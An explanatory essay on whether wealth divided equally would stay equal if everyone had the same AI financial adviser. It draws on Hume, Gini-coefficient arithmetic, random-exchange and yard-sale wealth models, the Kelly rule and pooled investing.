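# Would equal starting wealth stay equal if everyone had an excellent AI financial adviser?

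## The question, and the argument that equality would last

Wealth is what a person owns, such as a house, savings, shares or a stake in a business, minus what they owe, such as a mortgage. It does not include future wages. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel note in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), an essay on inequality after automation, that wealth has been much more concentrated than income in every time and place on record. People differ in how much they inherit, earn and save, and in their returns, meaning the yearly gain on each dollar they already have. AI financial advice would most directly affect returns. If everyone could consult an equally good adviser, rich and well-informed people might lose one of their old advantages.

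Suppose a government divides all wealth equally once and redistributes nothing afterwards. From the day of the division, everyone can use the same excellent AI financial adviser. Does inequality come back?

Equal starting wealth resembles a policy that has already been proposed. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) sorts the proposals for sharing the gains from very capable AI. One is "universal basic capital", under which the state gives people assets of their own, such as shares in an index fund (a fund that holds a small piece of every company in a market), instead of a regular cash payment. The paper also notes a worry that many people who receive cash might save too little, or invest their savings badly. An adviser is a much more obvious remedy for bad investing than for saving too little.

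### What is equal, and what the adviser does

The division equalizes only wealth. Everyone receives the same endowment, meaning the wealth they hold at the start, in the same mix of assets. The mix matters because two holdings with the same price today can have different futures. Trammell and Patel expect shares in firms to gain far more from automation than a cheap family house would, so if one person received a house and another received shares of equal value, their wealth would soon diverge. Talent, health, family and occupation stay as they were. A surgeon and a man too ill to work receive the same endowment, but the surgeon still earns a surgeon's pay.

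An AI adviser may only make recommendations, which the owner still has to read, believe and carry out, or it may move money and buy assets on the owner's behalf. Early versions of both exist. Claude and ChatGPT now have personal finance tools (PYMNTS, *Anthropic Launches Claude Personal Finance Ahead of Nasdaq Listing*, 2026), and the Canadian firm Wealthsimple has an assistant that can help customers move money and place trades (BNN Bloomberg, *Wealthsimple launches AI banking assistant that can help move money, place trades*, 2026). Some large American banks let outside AI agents see a customer's accounts but not move money on their own (PYMNTS, *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money*, 2026).

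That restriction may not last. Sheldon Mills, who led a review for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, wrote in *The Mills Review* (2026) that firms are moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them, and that consumers will soon have agents acting for them. According to the authority's summary, *AI and the future of retail financial services*, such systems will execute decisions "within agreed parameters". The owner would therefore still decide how much to spend this year and how much risk to bear, unless the owner handed over those decisions too.

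### What "stay equal" could mean

People have equal prospects if they all face the same chances of ending up rich or poor, and equal results if they all hold the same wealth at some later date. A looser standard requires only that inequality stay below a limit. Equal prospects can lead to very unequal results. Bruce Boghosian, in Scientific American's *Is Inequality Inevitable?*, describes a simulated economy in which everyone starts with the same wealth and the same odds, and one person ends up with practically all the wealth. Someone who cares only about prospects could call that economy equal. The argument for lasting equality is that people would also have equal results.

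We need a number for inequality to say whether it is below a limit. The usual measure is the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same wealth, to 1, when one person has everything. CORE Econ's *Measuring economic inequality*, part of an economics textbook, calculates it for three people by averaging the gaps in wealth between every pair, halving the result, and dividing by average wealth. The same method works for five people.

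Say each of the five starts with $100,000, and some years later they hold $60,000, $80,000, $100,000, $120,000 and $140,000. Of the ten possible pairs of people, four are $20,000 apart, three are $40,000 apart, two are $60,000 apart and one is $80,000 apart. These gaps add up to $400,000, or $40,000 on average. The Gini coefficient is half the average gap, $20,000, divided by average wealth, which is still $100,000, so it is 0.20.

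| Wealth of the five people (thousands of dollars) | Average gap | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 60, 80, 100, 120, 140 | 40 | 0.20 |
| 0, 10, 60, 100, 330 | 150 | 0.75 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 500 | 200 | 1 |

The coefficient in the third row is 0.75, the same as Trammell and Patel's figure for wealth in the United States. Their figure for US income before redistribution is 0.42. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

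Our World in Data's *Measuring inequality* (2023) explains that negative values, which arise when people owe more than they own, can push the Gini coefficient above 1, so statisticians usually drop them or count them as zero. A more serious weakness here is that the coefficient responds weakly to changes at the very top. If one person in a population of a million owned 1% of all wealth and the rest shared the other 99% equally, that person would be about ten thousand times as rich as anybody else, but the Gini coefficient would be about 0.01. A society could therefore stay well under a Gini limit and still contain a fortune large enough to buy a good deal of influence.

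### Where fortunes can separate

A single line of accounting governs every fortune in the thought experiment:

next year's wealth = this year's wealth × (1 + return) + earnings − spending

Someone with $100,000, a return of 4%, earnings of $40,000 and spending of $38,000 will have $106,000 a year later. All returns here are real, that is, after inflation. If earnings include gifts, bequests and state benefits received, and spending includes taxes and gifts made, the equation is true by definition. It doesn't describe how people behave, but it does imply that two people who start with the same wealth can end up with different wealth only if their returns, earnings or spending differed at some point.

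Small differences in returns can make equal fortunes unequal over time. If two people each leave $100,000 untouched for forty years, one earning 4% a year and the other 5%, the first ends with about $480,000 and the second with about $704,000.

The equation also shows that equal returns would preserve existing inequality. If everyone's wealth grows by 4% and nobody adds or withdraws anything, every gap grows by 4% and so does the average, so the Gini coefficient stays the same. Most of the people who have written about AI advisers and inequality feared this outcome. Scott Alexander, in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, summarises the fear that once AI does all the work, everyone will have about equally good AI investment advisers and make the same rate of return, so the distribution of wealth will stay roughly where it was when the change came. Alexander was responding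 to *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, which argues that brilliant people are scarce and hard to hire, but anyone who can pay for the computing power can have a copy of a brilliant AI, so upstarts lose their means of overtaking people who are already rich.

Start the same machinery from an equal division and it ought to freeze equality instead.

### The argument in four premises

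Set out in full, the case for lasting equality goes like this:

1. Everyone starts with equal wealth.
2. Fortunes separate only because returns differ.
3. Returns differ only because investors' skill and information differ.
4. AI advice makes everyone's skill and information equal.

Therefore fortunes stay equal.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Everyone starts with equal wealth (premise 1), nothing but a difference in returns can make their wealth unequal (premise 2), and everyone earns the same return (premises 3 and 4). Anyone who doubts the conclusion therefore has to find a false premise, and the word "only", which appears twice in the premises, is a good place to look.

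The first premise is a stipulation, so evidence cannot show it to be false. In practice, the division could be unequal if some people hid assets or officials misvalued private businesses, but the thought experiment rules out both.

The second premise is hard to reconcile with the accounting equation, which contains earnings and spending as well as returns. Two people with identical returns and different fortunes would refute it, and Alexander's essay describes an imaginary pair. Suppose that returns early in an AI boom multiply money a thousandfold in a year, and that everyone receives a basic income of $50,000. A person who invests half of it has $25 million at the start of the second year, while a friend who spent it all has only the next $50,000. Both had access to the same adviser. The figures are fanciful, but a gap would still open at ordinary returns, only more slowly. Christiano similarly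 argues in *Machine intelligence and capital* that if people invested all resources in the same way, the distribution would be "perfectly static", but that those who do not invest gradually lose their share to those who are patient.

Trammell and Patel require more for stability than the four-premise argument does. They think inequality in a fully automated economy, where income comes from capital, would settle at a fixed level if everyone faced the same tax rate, suffered no shocks to their wealth, saved at the same rate and earned the same rate of interest. An AI adviser could plausibly equalise the interest rate, but it can at best recommend a saving rate, and it does not set taxes. Evidence is needed to settle how much people's saving differs in practice and whether inequality that comes from thrift would be unfair.

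The third premise would be false if two investors with the same skill and information could earn different returns. Their returns could differ because of luck, different appetites for risk, or an investment open only to large investors. *If all invested dollars are managed by agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a very similar case in which everybody gets the same powerful AI at the same moment and tells it to earn the highest possible return. Some agents happen to choose better ideas at the start, the money they make pays for the next good opportunity, and their owners end up with astronomically larger shares than everyone else. This is conjecture, and it depends on the agents placing different bets. Wealth would not diverge this way if a first-rate adviser put every client into the same index fund. But if the adviser would tell clients to back particular companies, or if clients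 may insist on doing so, the third premise is doubtful however good the advice is.

The remaining premise, the fourth, is about AI itself. Trammell and Patel accept something close to it. They write that investing genius "will presumably not matter once the AIs are doing the investing", though they allow for some randomness in what the AIs produce. Mills claims more modestly that AI offers a chance to close the information gaps that have long led people into poor financial decisions. The premise would be false if people with the same adviser available still invested with unequal skill. This could happen because some people never consult it, ask it worse questions or ignore its answers, or because the system gives different people advice of different quality. An adviser that carries out its own advice avoids several of these failures, because users don't have to act on the advice themselves.

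Trammell and Patel expect that everyone with a given budget for advice will get the best advice that budget can buy. All budgets are equal at the start of the thought experiment. Once fortunes differ for any reason, budgets differ too, and a large investor can spread the cost of expensive analysis over more money. The thought experiment rules this out by giving everyone the same adviser permanently, but a real market might give richer investors better advice.

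### Hume's objection

David Hume made the opposite prediction in 1751. In "Of Justice", the third section of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, he wrote that however equal we make possessions, "men's different degrees of art, care, and industry will immediately break that equality".

Hume had some sympathy for equality as an ideal. In the preceding paragraph, he grants that a departure from equality takes more satisfaction from the poor than it gives to the rich, and he mentions Sparta and the land laws of Greek cities as signs that equality was not wholly impracticable. But he thought equality would not last by itself and that enforcing it would do more harm than the inequality it prevented. He argued that a state that suppressed art, care and industry would make everyone poor, and that a state that watched for each new inequality and corrected it would need so much authority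 that it would soon become a tyranny. His objection to continuing redistribution is separate from his prediction that equality would not last, and either could be right without the other.

The prediction depends partly on which of Hume's three qualities an adviser could supply. "Art" in eighteenth-century English meant acquired skill. An AI adviser can supply skill in investing, and this is the fourth premise. But Hume was writing about skill of every kind, and the skill of a surgeon or a builder affects earnings, which a financial adviser can do little to change.

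"Care" also has two parts. One is attention, such as reading the small print, paying debts on time and noticing a high fee. Software that acts for its owner can do all of this, probably better than most people. The other is restraint, the willingness to leave money alone. An adviser can urge restraint and make it easier, for example by moving savings out of reach on payday, but the owner has to agree to this.

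"Industry" means effort at work, which an adviser cannot supply for its client. Differences in industry enter the accounting equation through earnings, and they would keep making wealth unequal for as long as effort earns money. If machines did all the work, this source of inequality would disappear, but good advice would not be the cause.

So the adviser removes a good part of the differences in art, care and industry that Hume thought would break equality, but leaves a good part in place. Hume did not try to show how quickly the remaining differences would break it. He appealed to historians and common sense, and his only estimate of the speed is "immediately". His list also covers only personal qualities and, like the third premise, leaves out luck. Two people could match each other in art, care and industry, take identical advice, and still end up far apart because one of them was lucky.

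## Models in which equal people trade at random

Researchers can study luck by itself by simulating people who differ in nothing else. In a random-exchange model, a computer gives everyone the same wealth, picks two people at random and tosses a coin to decide which of them wins, so skill plays no part. It then moves some wealth from the loser to the winner and repeats the process with another pair, often millions of times.

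In *Twenty-five years of random asset exchange modeling*, Greenberg and Gao (2023) trace these models to the sociologist John Angle, who published the first one in 1986. Physicists arrived at the idea independently in the late 1990s because money passing between people reminded them of energy passing between colliding gas molecules. According to *Applications of statistical mechanics to economics* (2012), one early model began with the question of how inequality develops among equal people with equal initial endowments.

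### Trading fixed sums

That early model is also the simplest. Drăgulescu and Yakovenko (2000), in *Statistical mechanics of money*, gave every simulated person the same amount of money and let random pairs toss a coin for a small fixed sum. Nobody could go into debt, so if the loser could not pay, the trade did not happen. At first people's holdings spread out evenly on both sides of the average. Then people began to pile up near zero, where they could fall no further, while the lucky could keep rising. In the end the holdings settled into an exponential distribution:

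P(m) = (1/T) × e^(−m/T)

Here m is a person's money, T is the average, and P(m) is how common that amount is. The larger the amount, the fewer people have it. About 63% of people have less than the average, the poorest half hold about 15% of the money, and the richest tenth hold about 33%. The average gap between two people's money equals T, so the Gini coefficient is 0.5.

Equality disappears because there are many more unequal ways to divide the money than equal ones. Suppose three people have a dollar each. The money can be divided among them in ten ways: everyone has one dollar (one way), one person has all three (three ways), or the split is two, one and nothing (six ways). If they keep tossing a coin for a dollar at a time, all ten become equally likely in the long run, so the three people have equal amounts only a tenth of the time. With ten people and ten dollars, there are 92,378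 ways, only one of which is equal.

Drăgulescu and Yakovenko got the same exponential shape when the amount exchanged was a random fraction of the pair's average money, and again when they added firms that borrow, hire workers and sell products. Allowing debt made the result more unequal. If people have an average of 1,000 and can borrow up to 800, the Gini coefficient works out at 0.9.

This inequality is milder than it looks in one respect, because each person's holding keeps rising and falling even though the overall distribution stays the same. Someone with nothing today may be rich later. Drăgulescu and Yakovenko also warned against reading their result as a distribution of wealth, because money is only part of what people own.

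### The yard-sale model

A fixed stake is odd because a dollar matters much less to a millionaire than to someone who has two dollars. Chakraborti's 2002 paper, *Distributions of money in model markets of economy*, tied the stake to the poorer partner's wealth. Both partners put in as much as the poorer one owned, and the pot was split between them at random. Chakraborti simulated 1,000 people, and after 15 million trades more than 99% of them had nothing. Later versions mostly use a smaller stake, such as 20% of the poorer partner's wealth, and a coin toss decides who wins it.

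The science writer Brian Hayes named this the yard-sale model. Under an older rule, which Hayes called "theft and fraud", the loser hands over a fraction of their own wealth. A rich person who trades with a poor one under that rule risks a large sum to win a small one. Greenberg and Gao note that if people could refuse such trades, trading would stop as soon as anyone got ahead. In a yard-sale trade, both partners risk the same amount at even odds, so neither loses on average.

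Two trades show how the yard-sale rule makes equal wealth unequal. Anna and Ben have 100 each, and the stake is 20% of the poorer partner's wealth. Anna loses the first toss and pays Ben 20, leaving her with 80 and him with 120. The next stake is 20% of Anna's 80, which is 16. Anna wins it and ends with 96 to Ben's 104. Each has won once and lost once, but Anna is behind because she lost when the stake was larger. Under the theft-and-fraud rule, Ben would have lost 20% of his own 120 in the second trade, and Anna would have finished ahead, with 104 to his 96.

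The game is still fair. After two tosses Anna is equally likely to have 64, 96, 104 or 136, which average 100. But for someone who is poorer than all their trading partners, a win and a loss, in either order, multiply their wealth by 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96. After ten wins and ten losses, they go from 100 to about 66. *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (2025) describes the process as a random walk whose steps get shorter as a person's wealth approaches zero, which makes recovery harder and harder.

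Random trade can therefore lead to very different amounts of inequality, depending on what the loser hands over:

| What changes hands | Long-run outcome | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed sum | Exponential distribution | 0.5 |
| Each partner keeps half of their wealth, and chance divides the rest | Most people fairly near the average | about 0.27 |
| 20% of the loser's wealth | Most people fairly near the average | about 0.27 |
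| 20% of the poorer partner's wealth | One person owns everything | approaches 1 |

Wealth is unequal in every row of the table (no Gini coefficient is zero), but only the yard-sale rule produces complete wealth condensation, in which one person ends up with all the wealth.

### Why one person ends up with everything

Mathematicians have since proved that the wealth does not spread out again, which simulations could not rule out because they run for a limited time. *Local wealth condensation for yard-sale models with wealth-dependent biases* (Börgers and Greengard, 2024) states the theorem that, for any finite number of people, the economy converges with probability 1 to a state in which one person owns everything.

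1. Every trade is fair, so a person's expected wealth after the next trade is what they own now. Mathematicians call such a sequence a martingale.
2. Nobody can own less than nothing or more than the whole economy. A theorem of Joseph Doob's says that a fair game within fixed limits must eventually settle down. Suppose instead that someone's share of the wealth kept swinging from below 30% to above 40% and back. An outsider could bet on a rise each time it was low and stop each time it was high, and would make unlimited profits, which no strategy can do in a fair game.
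3. If everyone's wealth settles down, the amounts that change hands must shrink to nothing.
4. Every pair of people keeps meeting, and the stake is always the same fraction of the poorer partner's wealth. The stake can shrink to nothing only if the poorer partner's wealth does too.
5. So no two people can both keep any wealth. The total never changes, and the one person left has all of it.

The proof also shows that each person's chance of becoming the sole owner equals their starting share of the wealth, because their expected wealth never changes. If a thousand people start with equal wealth, each has a one in a thousand chance.

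Caution doesn't prevent condensation. Börgers and Greengard point out that the argument still works if some people stake a smaller fraction than others, as long as nobody's stake disappears, and that cautious people are exactly as likely to end up with everything as bold ones. Even a small advantage for the poor may not be enough. *Yard-Sale exchange on networks* (Bustos-Guajardo and Moukarzel, 2012) gives a formula for the odds that poorer partners need to avoid condensation. At a stake of 20%, they must win about 55% of the time. At 54%, they gain on average in each trade, but one person still ends up with everything, because a few very lucky people raise the average while the typical poor person keeps losing ground.

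Other changes to the rules do prevent it. In the simulations in *Kinetic Models of Wealth Distribution Having Extreme Inequality* (2023), complete condensation disappeared as soon as any fraction of the trades followed the Drăgulescu–Yakovenko rule. That rule lets a very poor person win a sum that is large compared with what they own, and so recover. Bustos-Guajardo and Moukarzel found that if people can trade only with certain neighbours, many stay rich, each surrounded by ruined trading partners. The theorem still holds, but it describes an economy in which people can escape poverty only through trades that shrink as they get poorer.

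### Redistribution and an advantage for the rich

No single person owns all the wealth in any real country, so *Oligarchy as a Phase Transition* (Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and colleagues, 2015) adds two features to make the yard-sale model more realistic.

The first is redistribution. Everyone pays a fraction τ of their wealth in each unit of time, and everyone receives an equal share of the proceeds. A person's net gain is then

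τ × (average wealth − own wealth)

If average wealth is 100 and τ is 2%, someone with 500 loses 8 and someone with nothing gains 2. This redistribution prevents one person from ending up with everything, and wealth settles into a stable distribution. The higher τ is, the more equal that distribution is.

The second feature biases the coin towards the richer partner by an amount proportional to the difference in their wealth, and a number ζ sets the strength of the bias. The coin is still fair between partners with equal wealth, so the bias takes effect only after luck has made one of them richer.

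The outcome depends on which number is larger. If ζ is below τ, nobody holds a noticeable share of a very large economy. If ζ is above τ, a vanishingly small group, in effect the richest person, holds a share of

1 − τ/ζ

and everyone else divides the remainder. An advantage twice as strong as the redistribution gives the richest person half of all wealth. *The Growth of Oligarchy in a Yard-Sale Model of Asset Exchange* (2016) adds that this share grows along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as it nears its final level.

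Li, Boghosian and Li (2016), in *The Affine Wealth Model*, also let people go into debt. They compared the model with ten surveys of American household wealth from 1989 to 2016, combined with the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans. For each survey they found the values of τ, ζ and a debt limit that best reproduced the share of wealth held by the poorest 10%, 20% and so on, with an average error under 0.16%. In every survey the best-fitting ζ was above the best-fitting τ, and the fitted model assigned between 22% and 32% of national wealth to the vanishingly small group at the top.

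The fit is remarkably close for a model with three adjustable numbers, but it is weak evidence that random trades made American wealth unequal. Li and colleagues refitted the numbers for each survey, and each time they had to assume that the distribution of wealth had stopped changing. Their estimate for the top also depends heavily on whether the model includes debt. The best fit for 2013 gave the top group about 8% of national wealth without debt and about 30% with it. No single American owns close to 30% of the country's wealth, so that figure can at most represent a small group of very rich households. Li and colleagues also tested a model in which people don't trade but independently gain or lose a fraction of their wealth, with some redistribution. It didn't match the details at the bottom and top of the distribution, but its average error was only about 2%.

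Boghosian goes further in Scientific American, arguing that luck matters much more than people usually think, because a model that ignores cleverness and hard work reproduces the overall shape of the wealth distribution. But Greenberg and Gao observe that a modeller can produce nearly any distribution by letting some trait, such as thrift, vary across the population. If models with and without differences between people can both match the real distribution, we can't tell from its shape which is right.

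### What good advisers would change

Boghosian and colleagues use the coin toss to represent all the different reasons someone might make a "mistake" in a trade, meaning that they pay too much or accept too little. One such reason is that the other person knows more about the goods. These mistakes move wealth from one person to the other, because exchanging things of equal value would leave each person's wealth unchanged.

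On this reading, an adviser would preserve equality only if it were perfect. If every client always knew the right price, the stake in every trade would be zero and everyone would keep their starting wealth. But the fourth premise of the argument for lasting equality is only that AI advice makes skill and information equal. People in the yard-sale model already have equal skill and information, and their wealth still diverges because they sometimes make mistakes.

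A very good adviser would make the stakes small, and cutting the stake to a tenth slows concentration by a factor of 100. If each trade stakes a fraction f of the poorer person's wealth, a win and a loss together multiply that wealth by (1 + f) × (1 − f), which is 1 − f². The pair of trades costs the person 4% of their wealth at a stake of 20%, but 0.04% at a stake of 2%.

Bustos-Guajardo and Moukarzel's formulas imply that the poorest people are ruined after roughly 2/f² rounds, where every person starts one trade per round. The time until one person dominates is roughly that number of rounds multiplied by the number of people.

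| Stake, as a share of the poorer partner's wealth | Rounds until the poorest are ruined | Rounds until one person dominates, among 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | about 50 | about 50,000 |
| 2% | about 5,000 | about 5 million |
| 0.2% | about 500,000 | about 500 million |

The last column matters little for a real country, because with hundreds of millions of people a sole owner would take too long to emerge at any plausible stake. The middle column matters more, and it doesn't depend on the size of the population. If a round took a week, the poorest would be ruined within a year at a stake of 20%, after about a century at 2%, and after almost 10,000 years at 0.2%. The weekly round is an assumption, but the ratios between the rows are the same for any length of round. An adviser that removed nine tenths of the typical pricing error could delay ruin from within a generation until after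 everyone now alive has died.

This could fail for two reasons. First, software that trades for its owner may trade far more often than a person would, and making a hundred times as many trades would cancel the benefit of staking one tenth as much on each. Second, a trade at a fair price can still turn out badly for one side. Someone who buys a fairly priced house loses if the main local employer closes the next year, and even perfect pricing would not remove this kind of chance from investment returns.

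Better advice would also change the balance between redistribution (τ) and the advantage of the rich (ζ). In Boghosian and colleagues' equations, the effect of τ on a population with no built-in advantage depends on the ratio of τ to the square of the stake, so the same tax has a much larger effect when mistakes are small. Boghosian's article in Scientific American lists better financial advice, along with cheaper loans, among the advantages that ζ represents, so giving everyone the same adviser should lower ζ. The article's values for the United States in 2016 are 0.036 for redistribution and 0.050 for the advantage. If redistribution stayed the same, the advantage would have to fall by a little more than 28% for the oligarchy to disappear from the model, but nobody knows how much of the advantage comes from advice. These values also measure effects per trade in the model's own units, so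 0.036 does not mean an annual tax of 3.6%, and the tax a real country would need has to be calculated separately.

### What economists object to

Most economists have never taken these models seriously. Even four who were sympathetic to physicists working on economics objected to them in *Worrying trends in econophysics* (Gallegati, Keen, Lux and colleagues, 2006). They argued that the physicists had carried over the conservation of energy along with the mathematics of physics, so that in a random-exchange model one person can gain only what another loses. People in an industrial economy also produce things, and total income grows. The economists concluded that models of exchange without production cannot realistically describe how such an economy generates income.

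The basic yard-sale model also leaves out the earnings and spending in the previous section's accounting equation, so people in it cannot save. The theorem's proof relies on the poor having no way to recover except by winning trades, whereas a real person who has lost everything can still earn wages.

People in the yard-sale model also have no reason to trade. Each trade is a gamble that gains nothing on average, so a sensible adviser would tell a client to decline it. Real buyers and sellers trade because each prefers what the other has, and both can be better off even if the price is slightly wrong. This difference only partly weakens the model. People have to buy food and housing whether or not they can judge the price exactly, so they could make pricing mistakes in trades that are well worth making. But if trades benefit both sides, welfare could grow even as wealth in the model becomes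 more unequal, and the model doesn't measure welfare.

Yakovenko and Rosser (2009), in *Colloquium*, answer that the transfers represent payments for goods and services, and that the model doesn't track the goods, many of which, like a haircut, disappear once used. They argue that production is no problem because producing more goods doesn't produce more money; people "cannot grow money on trees". This is a good defence of the Drăgulescu–Yakovenko model, which concerns only money. It is a weak defence of the yard-sale model as an account of wealth, because much of what people own is houses and companies, which people do create.

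The other answer is to add production. *Why Money Trickles Up* (2011) accepts the objection and says it led several researchers, including Ian Wright, to similar models at about the same time. In the model Wright published in 2005, as Greenberg and Gao describe it, everyone starts with equal wealth and nobody employs anyone. People with enough money then hire others at random, pay them wages from their own money and sell them goods. Employers who run short of money lay workers off. The population soon divides into employers, employees and unemployed people. Wealth among the employees follows an exponential distribution, and a few employers become far richer than everyone else. So identical people who start equal can also become unequal in an economy with work and wages, although Wright's employers gain from their position as well as from luck.

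There are few models of this kind. In *Ten years after "Worrying trends in econophysics"*, Ormerod (2016), one of the field's four original critics, still found that physicists' work on economics had little influence on economists or policy makers, partly because the physicists knew too little of the economics literature. Greenberg and Gao, who are much more sympathetic, call the field's models excellent demonstrations of the role of chance but say that they do not yet explain why real wealth is distributed as it is. The models are enough to show that people who start with equal wealth need not stay equal. Estimating how fast their wealth would diverge requires data on the gains and losses that real people make on what they own, most of which come from changes in the value of their assets, not from paying the wrong price in a trade.

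## Luck and risk-taking in investment

Luck affects investment returns, perhaps more than skill does. Jean-Philippe Bouchaud, a physicist who chairs the firm Capital Fund Management, guessed on the Stone Center's Inequality Podcast that financial markets are "maybe ninety percent luck and ten percent skill". So even if everyone invests with equal skill and nobody ever pays a wrong price, they can still earn different returns, whereas the third premise of the argument for lasting equality implies that they should all earn the same.

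Individual risk and market risk have very different effects on equality. Individual risk comes from luck that affects one investor and not others, as when a person has put all their money into a drug company and its only drug fails. Market risk, such as the risk of a recession, affects all investors together.

### How luck compounds

Suppose two people start with $100,000 each. In the first year one gains 25% and the other loses 15%, and for the next 29 years both earn exactly 5%. The lucky one is 47% richer after the first year and still 47% richer at the end, but the gap has grown from $40,000 to about $165,000. Returns multiply wealth, so a lucky year increases the amount on which a person earns every later return.

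Real investors have good and bad luck every year, and some of it cancels out. Let σ be the standard deviation of one year's luck, which means that a person's return lands within σ of the average in about two years out of three. (Strictly, σ measures the spread in the logarithm of the growth in wealth.) Over T years the spread grows to σ√T, not σT, because good years offset some of the bad ones. Burda, Wojcieszak and Zuchniak (2018), in *Dynamics of Wealth Inequality*, give the resulting inequality for a large population that starts equal, reinvests everything and has independent luck:

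Gini coefficient after T years = erf(σ√T / 2)

Here erf is the error function, a standard function in statistics that rises from 0 towards 1 as the number in brackets grows. After 30 years the formula gives these results:

| Individual risk a year (σ) | Gini coefficient | Median wealth, as a share of the average | Share of wealth held by the richest 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.56 | 55% | 11% |
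| 10% | 0.30 | 86% | 4% |
| 5% | 0.15 | 96% | 2% |
| 0 (everyone holds the same index fund) | 0 | 100% | 1% |

Halving the risk makes inequality take four times as long to reach the same level. With risk of 5% a year, a population would need 480 years to become as unequal as it would in 30 years at 20%. The average return doesn't appear in the formula because it raises every fortune in the same proportion. So an adviser that doubled everyone's average return would not slow the growth of inequality unless it also reduced individual risk.

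Luck would increase inequality much less if it added to wealth without multiplying it. *Inequality, mobility and the financial accumulation process* (2019) considers investors who start equal and earn each year's return only on their original wealth, never on past gains. Their Gini coefficient eventually falls towards zero, because their total gains grow faster than the differences between them. With an average return of 5% and a σ of 20%, it would peak at about 0.25 after 20 years and then slowly decline. The economist Alberto Bisin says on the Stone Center's podcast that "there's only so much you can do by adding stuff", contrasting earnings, which add to wealth, with returns, which multiply it.

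The formula leaves out earnings and spending, so it shows how luck in returns would affect wealth if nothing narrowed the gaps. In that case, the Gini coefficient approaches 1 over time for any σ above zero.

### A good bet that makes most people poorer

Boghosian's article in Scientific American describes a bet in which a player puts $100 on a table and tosses a fair coin. Heads adds 20% to the money on the table and tails removes 17%. The average gain on the first toss is $1.50, but a player who leaves everything on the table and gets five heads and five tails ends with $98.02, because each pair of one head and one tail multiplies the money by 1.20 × 0.83, or 0.996. The yard-sale model produces a similar slow loss.

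If a large number of people each tossed a coin 100 times, their average wealth would be $443, but the median player would have $82, and only about 46% would have more than they started with. A few very lucky players raise the average. Fewer than one in 500 would get 65 or more heads, but each of them would have over $20,000.

A player can do better by staking less. If a fraction f of the player's money is on the table at each toss, one head and one tail multiply the total by

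(1 + 0.20f) × (1 − 0.17f) = 1 + 0.03f − 0.034f²

Typical wealth grows fastest when f is 0.03 / 0.068, or about 44%. At that stake, it grows by about 0.33% a toss instead of shrinking by 0.2%. A player who stakes more than about 88% is likely to lose money in the long run.

The rule of staking whatever fraction of one's money gives the fastest long-run growth is named after John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) calculated how fast a gambler's money could grow given information about the outcome sent over an imperfect communication line. According to Tijms (2024), hardly anyone noticed the paper when it appeared.

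Another remedy is to pool bets. Two players can each put half their money on the other's coin and share the result equally after every toss. Their coins often land differently, and then they both gain 1.5%. Peters and Adamou (2015), in *An evolutionary advantage of cooperation*, show that pooling of this kind raises long-run growth even though nobody becomes more skilful and the average gain stays the same. *Cooperation dynamics in the networked geometric Brownian motion* (2019) explains why: pooling among N people cuts the risk each one bears from σ to σ/√N. Since risk lowers the long-run growth rate by roughly half its square, a pool of N people grows at about

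average return − σ² / (2N)

The larger the pool, the closer everyone gets to the full 1.5% a toss.

| What each player does for 100 tosses, starting with $100 | Median wealth | Average wealth | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes everything on their own coin | $82 | $443 | 0.81 |
| Stakes 44% on their own coin | $139 | $193 | 0.43 |
| Stakes everything in a pool of two | $190 | $443 | 0.64 |
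| Stakes everything in a pool of 100 | $436 | $443 | 0.10 |
| Stakes everything in one pool with the whole crowd | $443 | $443 | 0 |

The Kelly rule limits the damage from individual risk but lowers the average return. Pooling removes that risk without lowering the average, so it is the better advice wherever possible. An index fund pools the luck of hundreds of companies, and its holders don't have to know or trust one another.

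### If everyone holds the market

An index fund can't remove market risk. *Entrepreneurs, Chance, and the Deterministic Concentration of Wealth* (Fargione, Lehman and Polasky, 2011) reports that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had an average real return of 8% a year between 1871 and 2009, with a standard deviation of 19%. That is about as much risk as in the top row of the first table, where the Gini coefficient reaches 0.56. But if everyone starts with the same wealth and keeps all of it in the fund, a 30% fall takes the same amount from each person, so the Gini coefficient stays at zero.

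People may refuse to hold the fund because they think they know better. Bouchaud and the economist Roger Farmer built a model of investors who have no lasting differences in skill but disagree about the chances of future events and bet on their opinions. By luck, some hold the right opinion for a long time and become extremely rich, until their luck ends and others replace them. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020) reports a Gini coefficient of about 0.7 for wealth in this economy, compared with 0 if everyone shared beliefs. Wealth here includes the value of future income.

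This is the best case in the literature for what a common adviser could do. If clients replaced their own opinions with its forecasts, they would have no reason to bet against each other, and this source of inequality would disappear. Just hearing a better opinion would not be enough.

### Risk that people choose

Even people with identical beliefs may want different amounts of risk. A good adviser would ask about this and recommend different portfolios, so equally good advice would produce unequal returns.

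Market risk preserves equality only if everyone bears the same amount of it. Suppose two clients each start with $100,000. One puts everything into an index fund with the historical return and risk of the S&P 500, while the other puts half into the fund and half into a safe asset that earns 1%, rebalancing every year. After 30 years of typical luck, the first has about $630,000 and the second about $330,000. If half the population chose each portfolio, the Gini coefficient would be about 0.16, roughly what individual risk of 5% a year would produce.

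Over a long enough time, differences in risk-taking could matter far more. Trammell and Patel argue that if everyone saves at the same rate and can buy the same investments, people who roughly follow the Kelly rule will eventually own almost everything. More exactly, the probability that they hold at least any given fraction of the world's wealth, such as 99%, approaches 1 as time passes. Trammell and Patel add that the Kelly rule isn't the best way to invest in any other sense. A person who values security may sensibly choose slower growth.

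The coin bet shows why Kelly-like investors pull ahead. A player who stakes 44% typically gains about 0.5% a toss relative to one who stakes everything. After 1,000 tosses, the first typically has about 200 times as much as the second. Players who stake too little also fall behind, because they give up growth.

A Kelly-like strategy can be risky. With the same historical figures, and if people could borrow at 1%, following the Kelly rule would mean holding almost twice their own wealth in the index fund. A 30% fall in the market would then cost them nearly 60% of their wealth. An adviser might reasonably hesitate to recommend this, especially since nobody knows whether future returns will resemble those of 1871–2009.

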